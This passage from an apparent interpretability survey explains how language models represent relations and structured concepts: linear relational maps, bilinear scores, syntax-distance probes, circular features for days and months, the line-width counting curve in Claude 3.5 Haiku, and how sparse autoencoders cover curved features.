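Analogy tests measure how often this works. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", one calculates b − a + c and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. The word vectors mentioned earlier, whose score fell from 75% to below 30% on a larger test, were GloVe, a widely used set. That test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), has forty relations with fifty word pairs each, covering grammar, word formation, word meaning and facts. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) reports that later work found offsets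 capture inflections, such as plurals, better than derived words, and encyclopedic facts better than relations between word meanings.

A relation cannot have an exact offset if subjects with different vectors share an object. Suppose that adding v to the vectors for Miles Davis (s₁) and Louis Armstrong (s₂) must give the vector for "trumpet" (o). Then s₁ + v = o and s₂ + v = o, so s₁ = s₂. A test that accepts the nearest word tolerates some error, so an offset can still work if the subjects that share an object are close together.

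Symmetric relations fail for another reason. If "is married to" had an offset v, then o = s + v and s = o + v would both hold. Adding the two equations gives 2v = 0, so v would be zero and both spouses would have the same vector. Treating "husband of" and "wife of" as separate relations avoids this problem, because one can have the offset v and the other −v.

Where offsets do work, a list of feature directions can explain them. If "king" is the sum of a royal direction and a male direction, we get "queen" by subtracting the male direction and adding the female one. The offset is the difference between two directions already on the list.

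### Linear maps

A linear map can turn different subjects s₁ and s₂ into the same object because a matrix can map nonzero vectors to zero. If A(s₁ − s₂) = 0, then As₁ = As₂. A linear map can also represent a symmetric relation, since some matrices, such as reflections, return the original vector when applied twice.

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether linear maps describe how language models recall facts. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", they took the vector s from a middle layer at the last token of "Miles Davis", and the vector o from the final layer at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to produce "trumpet".

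Everything the model does between these two vectors amounts to a complicated function F(s). Close to any particular subject s₀, a first-order Taylor approximation replaces it with a linear map:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + [F(s₀) − Js₀]

J is the Jacobian of F at s₀, the kind of matrix the J-lens uses. The researchers calculated J and the constant in brackets for eight subjects and averaged each to get a matrix W and a vector b. W underestimated how much the output changes, probably because transformers rescale their vectors between steps, so the researchers multiplied W by a constant β greater than 1. The finished map is βWs + b. The procedure has no training step, although the researchers chose β and the layer by trying several values.

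They then applied each map to new subjects and measured its faithfulness, or how often it led to the same next token as the full model. The tests covered 47 relations and used only facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the map agreed with the model on most subjects. Offsets did considerably worse. For the relation between a company and its CEO, no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness, although GPT-J, the main model in the study, correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. The model must therefore recall some facts in ways these linear approximations do not capture.

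To test whether the model relies on what a map reads, Hernandez and colleagues ran the maps backwards. Cat Stevens plays the guitar, so his prompt produces a different final vector, o′. They solved for the change in Miles Davis's vector that should produce o′:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Adding Δs to the subject vector often made the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Δs was calculated with an approximate inverse of the map, because the exact inverse amplifies noise. For almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the map predicted the model's answer. An edit only needs the right direction of change, so a map can be good enough for editing even if it describes the model's calculation poorly.

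The maps can also recover facts that the model does not output. The researchers gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as the claim that England's capital is Oslo, and then had it complete the same sentence again. The model's top answer was correct only 2% of the time. When they applied the relation's map to the subject's vector, the correct answer came first 54% of the time and was among the top three 71% of the time.

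#### The matrix and the constant

The map consists of a matrix and a constant, and their importance varies between relations. Xia and Kalita repeated the procedure on GPT-J with relations from BATS and then left out the constant. On 14 relations between word forms, the matrix alone reached 90% faithfulness, compared with 95% for the full map. On other relations, it reached 40%, compared with 61%. An offset could not reproduce the word forms. But for the typical colour of things in several languages, which they tested on Llama-7b, adding the constant to the subject vector scored 45%, the matrix alone 19% and the full map 70%.

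Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, combined the matrix from one relation's map with the constant from another's. They tested OLMo-3-7B on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The complete map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 countries. Replacing its matrix with the one from the map for largest cities also gave 12 correct capitals, while the constant alone gave none. This suggests that the matrix extracts information about the country and the constant determines which relation the map applies.

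The exchange worked less well in the other direction, where the number of correct largest cities fell from 12 to 8. With a matrix from the map for currencies, the constant for capitals produced only 6 correct answers. The matrix therefore depends somewhat on the relation, but closely related questions can share one. A better test would exchange "father" and "mother", which have the same kind of answer, but the maps for those relations are almost never right even without an exchange.

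### Coarse properties instead of relations

If two relations can share a matrix, a map may represent something more general than the relation it was estimated from. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Three of the relations gave the gender that people stereotypically associate with an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic. The maps for these three were almost interchangeable, each with a faithfulness of around 0.65 on any of the three sets. The occupation map did better on characteristics than the characteristic map did.

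Many other relations formed similar groups. Maps from a city, a landmark or a person's name to a country worked on each other's subjects, as did maps for the antonyms of adjectives and of nouns. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly extract coarse properties, such as "country" or "gender", rather than specific relations. A map that gives the first letter of a word also worked for superlatives, but probably because "fast" and "fastest" begin with the same token rather than because the two relations are similar in meaning.

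If the vector for the Eiffel Tower already contains a France feature, a map can succeed just by extracting that feature, so its success doesn't show that the model represents "is located in" as an operation on places. A list of directions can describe this case fairly well with an entry for France and some indication that the entry is a country. Neither such a list nor a coarse map would distinguish the country where someone was born from the country where they work.

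#### Compressing the maps

Shared properties should make a collection of maps highly redundant. In GPT-J, each matrix has 4,096² entries, so the matrices for 47 relations contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a tensor network, a set of small arrays that are multiplied together. In the simplest version, the matrix for relation r has the form

A_r = c₁(r)T₁ + c₂(r)T₂ + … + c_K(r)T_K

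The K matrices Tₖ are the same for every relation. Only the weights cₖ(r) differ, and the network computes them from the model's vector for the relation's name. All the matrices read from one small subspace and write to another. With K = 30 and 50 dimensions for each subspace, the network has about 610,000 parameters.

Networks with fewer than a million parameters were more faithful than separate low-rank matrices of similar total size. They also beat the maps estimated from Jacobians, which averaged 0.41, but that comparison is uneven because Christ and colleagues trained their networks on the correct answers. On pairs left out of training, the networks averaged 0.42 over an extended set of 79 relations, compared with 0.30 for always guessing the most common answer.

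The networks could produce a working map for a new relation only if the training set contained a very similar one. Arithmetic was an exception, since after a network trained on relations such as "plus 6" and "times 9", its maps for unseen operations were right 96% of the time. Numbers may be arranged more regularly than facts about the world, or the training set may have covered arithmetic more densely. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

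### Why some relations have good maps

Rohweder and colleagues found that they could predict how well a map would work without knowing the relation. They placed each subject in the neutral prompt "... is known for" and used averaged Jacobians, much like the J-lens, to list the tokens its vector made more likely. They then checked how high the model's answer to the actual question ranked in this list. Across 28 relations, the typical rank had a correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the map. Capitals ranked high in the lists for countries, and the map for capitals was 88% faithful. The names of people's fathers rarely ranked high, and that map was only 7% faithful.

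However, faithfulness scores can be misleadingly high. Merullo, who studied the same data, dropped "landmark on continent" because 74% of the answers are Antarctica, so a map that always gave that answer would look good. The scores are also based only on the first token of each answer. For the relation between a person and the university they attended, OLMo-3-7B answered "University" for 54 of 91 people. Two relations with years as answers initially had perfect scores because the first token was always a space. After Rohweder and colleagues corrected this, the scores fell to 74% and 79%.

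A relation can also score poorly because the estimate is inaccurate. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe instead of using derivatives. The probe takes the vector for a text and predicts the probability that the model would give each answer to a question about the text, such as whether it is in the past, present or future tense. This revealed linear structure that the Jacobian method had missed. The results varied with the model and the wording of the question. The probes also had only a few possible answers to choose from, so the results do not show that relations with hundreds of answers are linear.

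#### Frequency in the training data

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the training data. They used the OLMo models, whose training text is public, and counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared in the same training sequence. They scored each map by how often using it to edit the subject's vector changed the model's answer as intended. This success rate correlated at 0.82 with the average number of joint appearances, 0.66 with the subject's frequency and 0.59 with the object's.

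The maps' success rate rose above 90% once a relation's pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. The stage of training at which this happened made little difference, and relations that passed the threshold early usually had good maps early.

Models can recall rarer facts without a good linear map. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits worked for only 44% of stars. These stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. Looking only for linear maps would miss much of what the model knows about them.

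The study does not prove that frequency causes linearity, because frequent pairs may also be simpler or have more distinctive names. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between joint appearances and faithfulness, compared with 0.74 for their own measure. However, they counted joint appearances within whole documents and used a different test of map quality. The two explanations are compatible, because a subject's vector probably evokes the things that often appear with it.

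### Bilinear scores

A linear map starts from the subject and predicts the object. A bilinear score takes both vectors and measures how well they fit together:

score(s, o) = sᵀMo = Σ Mᵢⱼsᵢoⱼ

The sum runs over every pair of entries. To see why this form is flexible, suppose that all entities have perpendicular vectors of length one, and let M be the sum of soᵀ, the tensor product of the subject and object vectors, over all true facts of a relation. The score is then 1 for every true pair and 0 for every other pair, even if several subjects share an object or one subject has several objects.

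Logical operations on relations also become simple operations on matrices. Swapping subject and object gives the same score if we transpose the matrix, since sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs. "Wife of" can therefore use the transpose of the matrix for "husband of", and a symmetric relation has a matrix equal to its own transpose. Multiplying matrices chains relations together. In the product

M_mother M_husband = Σ s(o · s′)o′ᵀ

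the dot product o · s′ is 1 when the mother in one fact is the wife in another, and 0 otherwise. The result links each child to their mother's husband.

Attention heads in transformers compute scores of this kind when they match a query with a key, and the similarity score in propositional probes has the same form.

#### The reversal curse

A model that has learned "A is the parent of B" often cannot infer that B is the child of A. Researchers call this the reversal curse. *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) studied it in small transformers trained from scratch on 1,000 invented families. Each family had ten members and 36 facts about who was whose husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother or sister. For half of the families, the training data left out all the facts about fathers and mothers. The model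 could infer these from the other facts by learning from the complete families how the relations are connected.

All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. With little weight decay, they did badly on the missing facts. With more weight decay, some models still failed while others became almost perfect, depending on the random starting point. The models that failed and those that succeeded had therefore learned to use the same facts differently.

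Kim and colleagues then compared three ways of reading relations from the vectors of people's names: a bilinear score, linear maps and offsets. In a model that had overcome the curse, the bilinear score identified the right person more than 95% of the time in the middle layers. Linear maps and offsets stayed near or below a third, which is the accuracy of random guessing within the right family. All three did poorly in a model that had not overcome the curse. Offsets worked only for husbands and wives. They could not have worked exactly for fathers, because adding the same offset to siblings' different vectors gives different results, while siblings share a father.

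The comparison gives the bilinear score some advantage. The researchers fitted its matrix, which has about 800,000 entries for each relation, to data on 1,250 people, but estimated each linear map from ten examples (they also tried 100 and 500). The probe's flexibility cannot fully explain its success, though, because the same method failed on the model with the reversal curse, and the test used families that were not in the fit. The matrices also passed the algebraic tests. The transpose of the matrix for "husband" worked for "wife", and the product of the matrices for "mother" and "husband" worked for "father".

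#### Consistent edits

Kim and colleagues edited the weights of one layer in the same models to give a woman a new husband, then checked whether the models also named her as his wife and him as her children's father. Both kinds of model learned the new fact, but only those that had overcome the reversal curse usually changed the related facts too. Those models also left unrelated facts intact more often. A model's best bilinear probe accuracy explained 94% of the variance in how well its edits spread to related facts.

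This strong correlation does not show that the bilinear structure causes edits to spread. The models fall largely into two groups, those that learned how the relations fit together and those that did not, and these groups might differ in many ways. Edits also worked best in layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the bilinear score was most accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to take effect while the model is still building the representation. They have not looked for the bilinear structure in large pre-trained models, or removed it to see whether consistent editing disappears.

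### Distances and syntax trees

Some relations are a matter of degree. A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "the dog chased the cat yesterday", "dog", "cat" and "yesterday" each link to "chased", so any two of them are two links apart.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix B that makes squared distances match these numbers:

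|Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ|² ≈ number of links between words i and j

The vectors hᵢ and hⱼ come from the network, and the same matrix B has to work for all sentences. Hewitt and Manning fitted B to sentences with known trees. To recover the tree of a new sentence, they calculated the distances between its words and connected all the words with the set of links that had the smallest total distance. The method worked for the language models ELMo and BERT, but not for baseline representations. According to Lee and colleagues, Hewitt and Manning chose a linear transformation to keep the probe from learning to parse by itself.

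#### Why the distance is squared

Ordinary distances cannot reproduce even this small tree. "Dog" and "cat" would each have to be at distance 1 from "chased" and at distance 2 from each other, which is possible only if they lie on exactly opposite sides of it. "Yesterday" would then have to lie exactly opposite both "dog" and "cat", which is impossible because they are at different points.

*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) explains that squared distances solve the problem. Each link in the tree is assigned a vector of length one, perpendicular to all the others. The root, "chased", is at zero, and every other word is at the sum of the vectors on the path from the root. The first "the" is at e₁ + e₂, where e₁ is the vector for the link from "chased" to "dog" and e₂ is the vector for the link from "dog" to "the". "Cat" is at e₃, the vector for the link from "chased" to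 "cat". The difference between the two words' positions is e₁ + e₂ − e₃, and by Pythagoras's theorem its squared length is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the number of links between them.

The same argument applies to any two words, because the shared part of their paths cancels out and each remaining link adds 1 to the squared length. A tree of n words therefore needs n − 1 dimensions, one for each link. Later work commonly uses projections with 64 dimensions, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) does, which is enough to arrange a 65-word sentence exactly. If the directions are only nearly perpendicular, as random directions in a high-dimensional space are, the distances are still approximately right, for the same reason that superposition works.

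As with binding IDs, the relations between the vectors encode the structure. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves that the distances between all the words completely determine the links in the tree. No single direction represents "two links apart", and the position of one word gives little information about the tree without the positions of the others.

The distances between words do not determine what the links mean. The distance from "dog" to "chased" equals the distance from "chased" to "dog", and it is the same whether the dog is the subject or the object. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have trees of the same shape, with both animals one link from the verb. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) therefore uses both the length and the direction of the difference between two projected words. According to *Probing Syntax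 in Large Language Models* (2025), this polar probe predicts the type and direction of each link as well as the tree's shape. In effect, it uses a distance to indicate whether two words are linked and an offset to indicate the kind of link.

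## Concepts arranged on circles and curves

Relations can hold between separate items, such as a country and its capital, but also among the values of a single concept. For example, March follows February, and 40 is closer to 42 than to 90. A network can represent these relations by how it arranges the values in its activation space.

Suppose a network places the twelve months on a circle, 30 degrees apart, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). "Three months later" then moves January by (−1, 1) and April by (−1, −1), so no fixed vector expresses the relation. Rearranging the months would not help. Four steps of three months lead back to the start, so an exact offset v would have to satisfy 4v = 0, and v would be zero. One linear map works for every month, however. It is the 90-degree rotation

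A = [0 −1; 1 0]

which turns (x, y) into (−y, x).

Single months are still easy to read. The dot product with January's vector is 1 for January, 0.87 for December and February, and lower for the rest, so a threshold of 0.95 picks out January. A researcher could therefore list twelve directions in a two-dimensional plane, each of which detects one month. No entry would show that February comes after January, because the order appears only in the angles between the directions.

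### Features that do not split into directions

In 2024 researchers found circles of this kind in language models. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, first had to define when a feature truly needs more than one dimension. For them, a multi-dimensional feature assigns a list of numbers to every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits these lists into two parts that

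- are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be, or
- are never active together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction.

If neither kind of split exists, the feature is irreducible. The circle of months is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other (if x is 1, y must be 0) and most months need both coordinates.

Real activations never fit these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores to measure how closely they fit. The first is how much information one coordinate gives about the other, measured at the rotation where that amount is smallest. The second is the largest share of points that fall close to zero along any single direction. A circle should score high on the first and low on the second.

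Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders trained on the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They expected an autoencoder to cover a circle with many similar directions, so they grouped dictionary entries by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the correct order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the two scores combined. The researchers found few other groups that they could interpret, and they do not know whether few exist or their method missed them.

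Questions such as "Which day is two days from Monday?" test whether models use their circles for days and months. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but correctly answered only 8 and 10, so having a circle is not enough for a model to calculate with it.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues then fitted a probe that maps the activation vector at the day's token to a point on the circle. They moved this point to another day and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this change shifted the answer almost as much as copying the whole vector from a question about the other day. When they put the point inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

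### Whether models calculate with the circles

These experiments show that the models read the day or month from the circle, but not that they find the answer by rotation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. Rotation had been a natural expectation because small networks trained only on modular addition do combine angles.

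The evidence comes from activation patching between addition prompts and questions about months. When Feucht and colleagues copied the part of the activations that carries the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from a question about months into an addition prompt produced the expected sum, or the sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never produced a month. Among questions such as "twenty months after October" that the model answered incorrectly, patching still revealed the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases.

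The model does use circles for the addition, but they suit decimal numbers and not the calendar. For several periods T, including 2, 5 and 10, it places a number n at the point

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

On the circle with period 10, for example, 4 and 14 share a point. In layer 18, 28 neurons perform much of this addition, in groups that each handle one period. The circle of months is present at the month's token in all layers. At the last token, where the addition happens, a circle for the answer appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25. The calendar circle therefore seems to encode the input and output of the calculation. This is consistent with the earlier interventions, since moving a point on the input circle changes which number the model adds.

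It is unclear whether points between two days on the circle represent times between them. Engels and colleagues had noticed that in Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees along the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much as phrases such as "late evening".

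Gupta and colleagues also had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector for Wednesday along the circle had almost no effect on the predicted hour, but an equally large move in a direction outside the circle shifted it by one to two hours. When they moved a vector steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. The weekday circle therefore behaves like seven separate states in a circular order, and a smooth curve drawn through them can suggest intermediate values that the model does not represent.

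### The curve that counts characters

Many more values are involved when a model has to count. Text such as old emails often has a fixed line width, and to predict where a line ends, a model has to compare the number of characters so far with that width and decide whether the next word fits. It receives only tokens, which do not come with a character count. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, does this, using prose that they had wrapped to widths of 15 to 150 characters. (A manifold, in this literature, is a smooth shape such as a curve or surface.)

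Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150 and compared the averages. Six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance, and within them the averages formed a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix. A linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which on its own might suggest that the model stores the count along one direction.

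#### Why the curve bends

The model would need 150 dimensions to give each count its own perpendicular direction. If it used a single direction instead, neighbouring counts would have to differ by more than the noise, so the vector for 150 would be far longer than the vector for 1. Transformers handle this badly because they rescale their vectors between steps, which removes most differences in length. A curve in a few dimensions keeps the lengths similar, and bending it leaves more room between neighbouring counts.

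The bends also cause regular interference. Ideally, the vector for 42 would be similar to those for 41 and 43 and perpendicular to those for distant counts. Gurnee and colleagues built such a set of vectors for points on a circle and kept only its five most important dimensions. After this reduction, the similarities were high for neighbours, negative further away, and positive again beyond that. Haiku's vectors have the same pattern.

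#### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku stores the line width on a similar curve, at the tokens that mark line breaks. Certain attention heads compare the two curves by rotating one of them. A simplified version in two dimensions places count i at the angle iφ and width w at the angle wφ, for some small angle φ. If a head turns the count's vector by a further δφ before taking the dot product, the result is

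score = cos((w − i − δ)φ)

The attention score is highest when δ characters remain (w − i = δ, where w is the line width and i is the character count). The head then attends strongly to the line break, whatever the line width. The score is bilinear, like the scores that link a subject to an object. If the count and the width were single numbers, a bilinear score could only multiply them, and the product i · w does not peak at a particular number of remaining characters.

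One head cannot measure the remaining space alone. For example, one head's output was about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku combines several heads with different rotations, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the values in the relevant range. For the final decision about a line break, the model stores the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a linear readout of their difference can show whether the word fits. Such a readout ranked places with a line break above places without one 91% of the time.

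Two interventions show that the model uses the curve. Removing the six dimensions in an early layer made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also took a prompt whose current line had reached 42 characters and replaced the average vector for that count with the averages for other counts. This changed whether the model started a new line or continued with the word "aluminum".

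#### Open models

Claude's weights are not public, so other groups have looked for the curve in other models. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, examined Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 8B and Pythia 410M. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, credit them with finding helical curves in open models, and replicated the result in Llama 3.1 8B. In that model, three dimensions accounted for 96.8% of the variance between the averages. As the count increases, the curve rotates in two of these dimensions and rises almost steadily along the third. Removing all three greatly increased the model's errors in placing line breaks, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

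Todd and colleagues then trained the model to bring its activations closer to a perfect helix, without rewarding it for correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But when they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, which complicates the evidence that the helix matters. Training towards the helix must have improved something else as well.

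#### When the curve is there but unused

A model may also ignore the curvature. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct which of two numbers is larger. The numbers lie on a curve, yet the model copies one reading of each number along a single direction and adds the results:

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, and v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular. Changing the activations within this plane predictably changed the model's answer. MLP neurons first compare the numbers within limited ranges, and later neurons combine the results.

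Finding the larger of two numbers only requires knowing whether their difference is positive, which a weighted sum can compute. The line-breaking heads have to respond when a particular number of characters remains, so they need a score that peaks at that number. A curved arrangement is therefore a reason to test whether the model's calculation uses the curve, and the answer may differ from task to task.

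### Sums of curved features

Circles and curves can still satisfy Olah's two tenets, addition and scaling, and researchers can read their coordinates with dot products. Engels and colleagues explain that their title denies only that the features are one-dimensional. Their version of the superposition hypothesis is

x = Σ Vᵢfᵢ

where fᵢ is the short list of coordinates for feature i, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in the activation space. The subspaces for different features are nearly perpendicular, as single directions are in ordinary superposition. In their plots, the circles usually also had a dimension for intensity, so the full shape was closer to a cone, which narrows to a point as the feature weakens.

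Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, write a similar hypothesis with ordinary and curved features side by side:

x = Σ aⱼcⱼ + Σ pᵣ

Each cⱼ is an ordinary feature direction with a positive strength aⱼ, and each pᵣ is a point on some curve or surface. Mackey and colleagues call this the weak linear representation hypothesis. The weak form that Smith described makes no claim about features without a direction, whereas this version covers the whole vector and requires it to be a sum of nearly perpendicular terms.

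They also propose a test to separate the two sums. The tangent space at x contains the directions in which x can move slightly and remain a vector the network might produce. An ordinary feature acⱼ can become stronger or weaker, which moves it along cⱼ, so it lies in its own tangent space. A point on a circle can only move around the circle. At (cos θ, sin θ) the tangent is (−sin θ, cos θ), which is perpendicular to the point's own vector. Projecting x onto its tangent space should therefore keep the ordinary features and remove the circular ones.

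Splitting activations into a tangent part and a remainder separated the two tasks of a small network that Mackey and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 53 and to reproduce a sparse list of eight numbers. With only the tangent part, the network still reproduced the list but did no better than chance at addition. With only the remainder, it could add but not reproduce the list. The two tasks used about 12 of the network's 16 dimensions, so their features did not have to overlap. Results varied across language models. For intermediate values in arithmetic, the tangent part alone gave clearer J-lens readings than the full vector in Qwen2.5 7B, but worse ones in OLMo-2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B.

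The test can also miss curved features that obey the scaling tenet. If the strength of a circular feature varies, its points form a cone and can move directly towards or away from zero. Each point then lies in its own tangent space, as with ordinary features. Mackey and colleagues present the test as a heuristic without guarantees.

### Position stored as magnitude

A stronger counterexample comes from recurrent networks. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs of different sizes to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. The network has to store the whole sequence in one vector. The smallest networks gave each symbol the same direction in every position and used the length of the vector to mark the position. If each position is a tenth as strong as the one before,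 the sequences "a b c" and "b a c" become

a + 0.1b + 0.01c

b + 0.1a + 0.01c

The network outputs the symbol with the largest contribution, which is "a" in the first case. It then receives that output as input and uses it to remove "a" from the vector, which leaves "b" as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

The code is still a sum, but it breaks the scaling tenet because a longer vector for "a" means an earlier position instead of a stronger "a". The code resembles marking "red" and "square" with a strength of 2 to show that they belong together. In this simplified form, it is also a tensor product code whose role vectors have only one entry each. These role vectors are multiples of each other, so no linear unbinding step can isolate the second symbol.

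To find out which code each network used, Csordás and colleagues tried to change symbols in the stored sequence in three ways. The first two replace a subspace that they had assigned to a position or to a pair of neighbouring symbols. The third adds the difference between two symbol vectors, scaled for the position. The table gives the share of edits that produced the intended sequence:

| Size of the vector | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Scaled difference |
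|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The main evidence is that both kinds of subspace fail in the smallest networks, even though those networks repeat at least 95% of sequences correctly. The search method probably didn't cause this failure, since it found subspaces in equally small networks that did not receive their own outputs as input. Results from probes are consistent with this. In networks of size 64, neither a linear probe nor a small neural network could read the whole sequence at once, but probes that removed each symbol before reading the next one could. The last column alone would be weak evidence, because scaled differences also work in large networks that do have a subspace for each position.

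Csordás and colleagues suggest that the small networks are too small to give each of the nearly 300 combinations of symbol and position its own direction. With the onion code, the networks need only 30 directions. Language models also have to fit many features into limited space, so they might use similar codes, but the study did not test this. The code is also much less useful for most tasks, because a network can read the symbols only in order. The onion code is a counterexample to the claim that all networks store everything linearly, but it gives little reason to expect the same code in a transformer, whose attention heads can look up earlier tokens in any order.

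### How sparse autoencoders cover a curve

A sparse autoencoder can represent a curved feature even though each of its dictionary entries is a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues distinguish two ways it can do this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). In global capture, a small fixed group of entries spans the subspace that contains the curve, and the strengths of those entries change smoothly along the curve. In local tiling, each entry covers one part of the curve and is inactive elsewhere.

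When months are arranged on a circle, training favours a dictionary with one entry for each month over a smaller one that also covers the circle. Strengths cannot be negative, so two entries can reach only the points between them, and covering the whole circle takes at least three, for example 120 degrees apart. With three entries of length one, the strengths needed for a month add up to about 1.6 on average. With twelve entries, each month needs only its own entry, with strength 1. Both dictionaries rebuild the months exactly, but the one with twelve entries has a lower sparsity penalty. The drawback is that it leaves fewer entries for other features.

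Tiles can describe a curve well. The dictionary that Gurnee and colleagues used had ten such features for Haiku's character count, covering ranges such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. Usually two or three neighbouring features were active, and together they closely approximated all 150 averages. Dictionaries of other sizes learned similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues still describe a "complexity tax", because in terms of tiles, the rotation that compares two curves becomes a large set of separate connections between features.

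Bhalla and colleagues found a less orderly picture in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 and measured how many entries it takes to rebuild each of several known curves. Adding entries kept improving the reconstructions well beyond the number of dimensions that each curve occupies. On the curve for years, for example, some entries responded to a decade, while others responded to the last digit and became active every ten years. They call this mixture "dilution", in which many redundant entries overlap and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

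When an autoencoder has more entries for a concept than the concept has dimensions, it can use different groups of entries on different parts of the curve. The proposed explanation for this patchwork is that the training loss depends on reconstruction and sparsity, and a patchwork can do well on both. In tests on artificial data made from known shapes, autoencoders came closest to global capture, where one group covers the whole shape, when about four entries were active at a time. With fewer, they split shapes among unrelated groups, and with many more, the entries overlapped redundantly. Real activations contain many concepts with different numbers of dimensions, so the number of active entries that suits one curve may not suit another.

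Recovering a curve from a trained dictionary requires finding the entries that belong together. Engels and colleagues used cosine similarity, which can miss these entries because those that span a subspace may be perpendicular, as may those that tile distant parts of a curve. Bhalla and colleagues instead estimate how the activity of one entry changes the probability that another is active, with all other entries held fixed. The effect is positive when entries jointly represent the curve and negative when they tile different parts of it. In a comparison using only three entries each for colours, days and temperatures, this method grouped the entries correctly and cosine similarity did not.

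The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias when applied to a whole dictionary. It also found one that nobody had looked for, representing degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But entries that respond to several concepts can blur the groups, and Bhalla and colleagues consider the method a workaround until there are autoencoders that find curves directly.

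## What probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors miss

In 2024, Wattenberg and Viégas predicted that if researchers searched for a list of directions in a network that combines features by a rule, the list would contain the same concept several times and lack rare combinations. They also argued that a direction that predicts a behaviour well might be ineffective for changing it. They called their arguments conjectural, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on all of them.

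### Duplicate features

The argument about repeated concepts uses matrix binding, which marks a role by multiplying the filler's vector by a matrix. Take m concepts with nearly perpendicular directions v₁ to vₘ. Let x and y be two independent sums of these directions, in which each concept is present with probability 1/m. If a network stores the ordered pair as z = x + Ay, where A is a random orthogonal matrix, then

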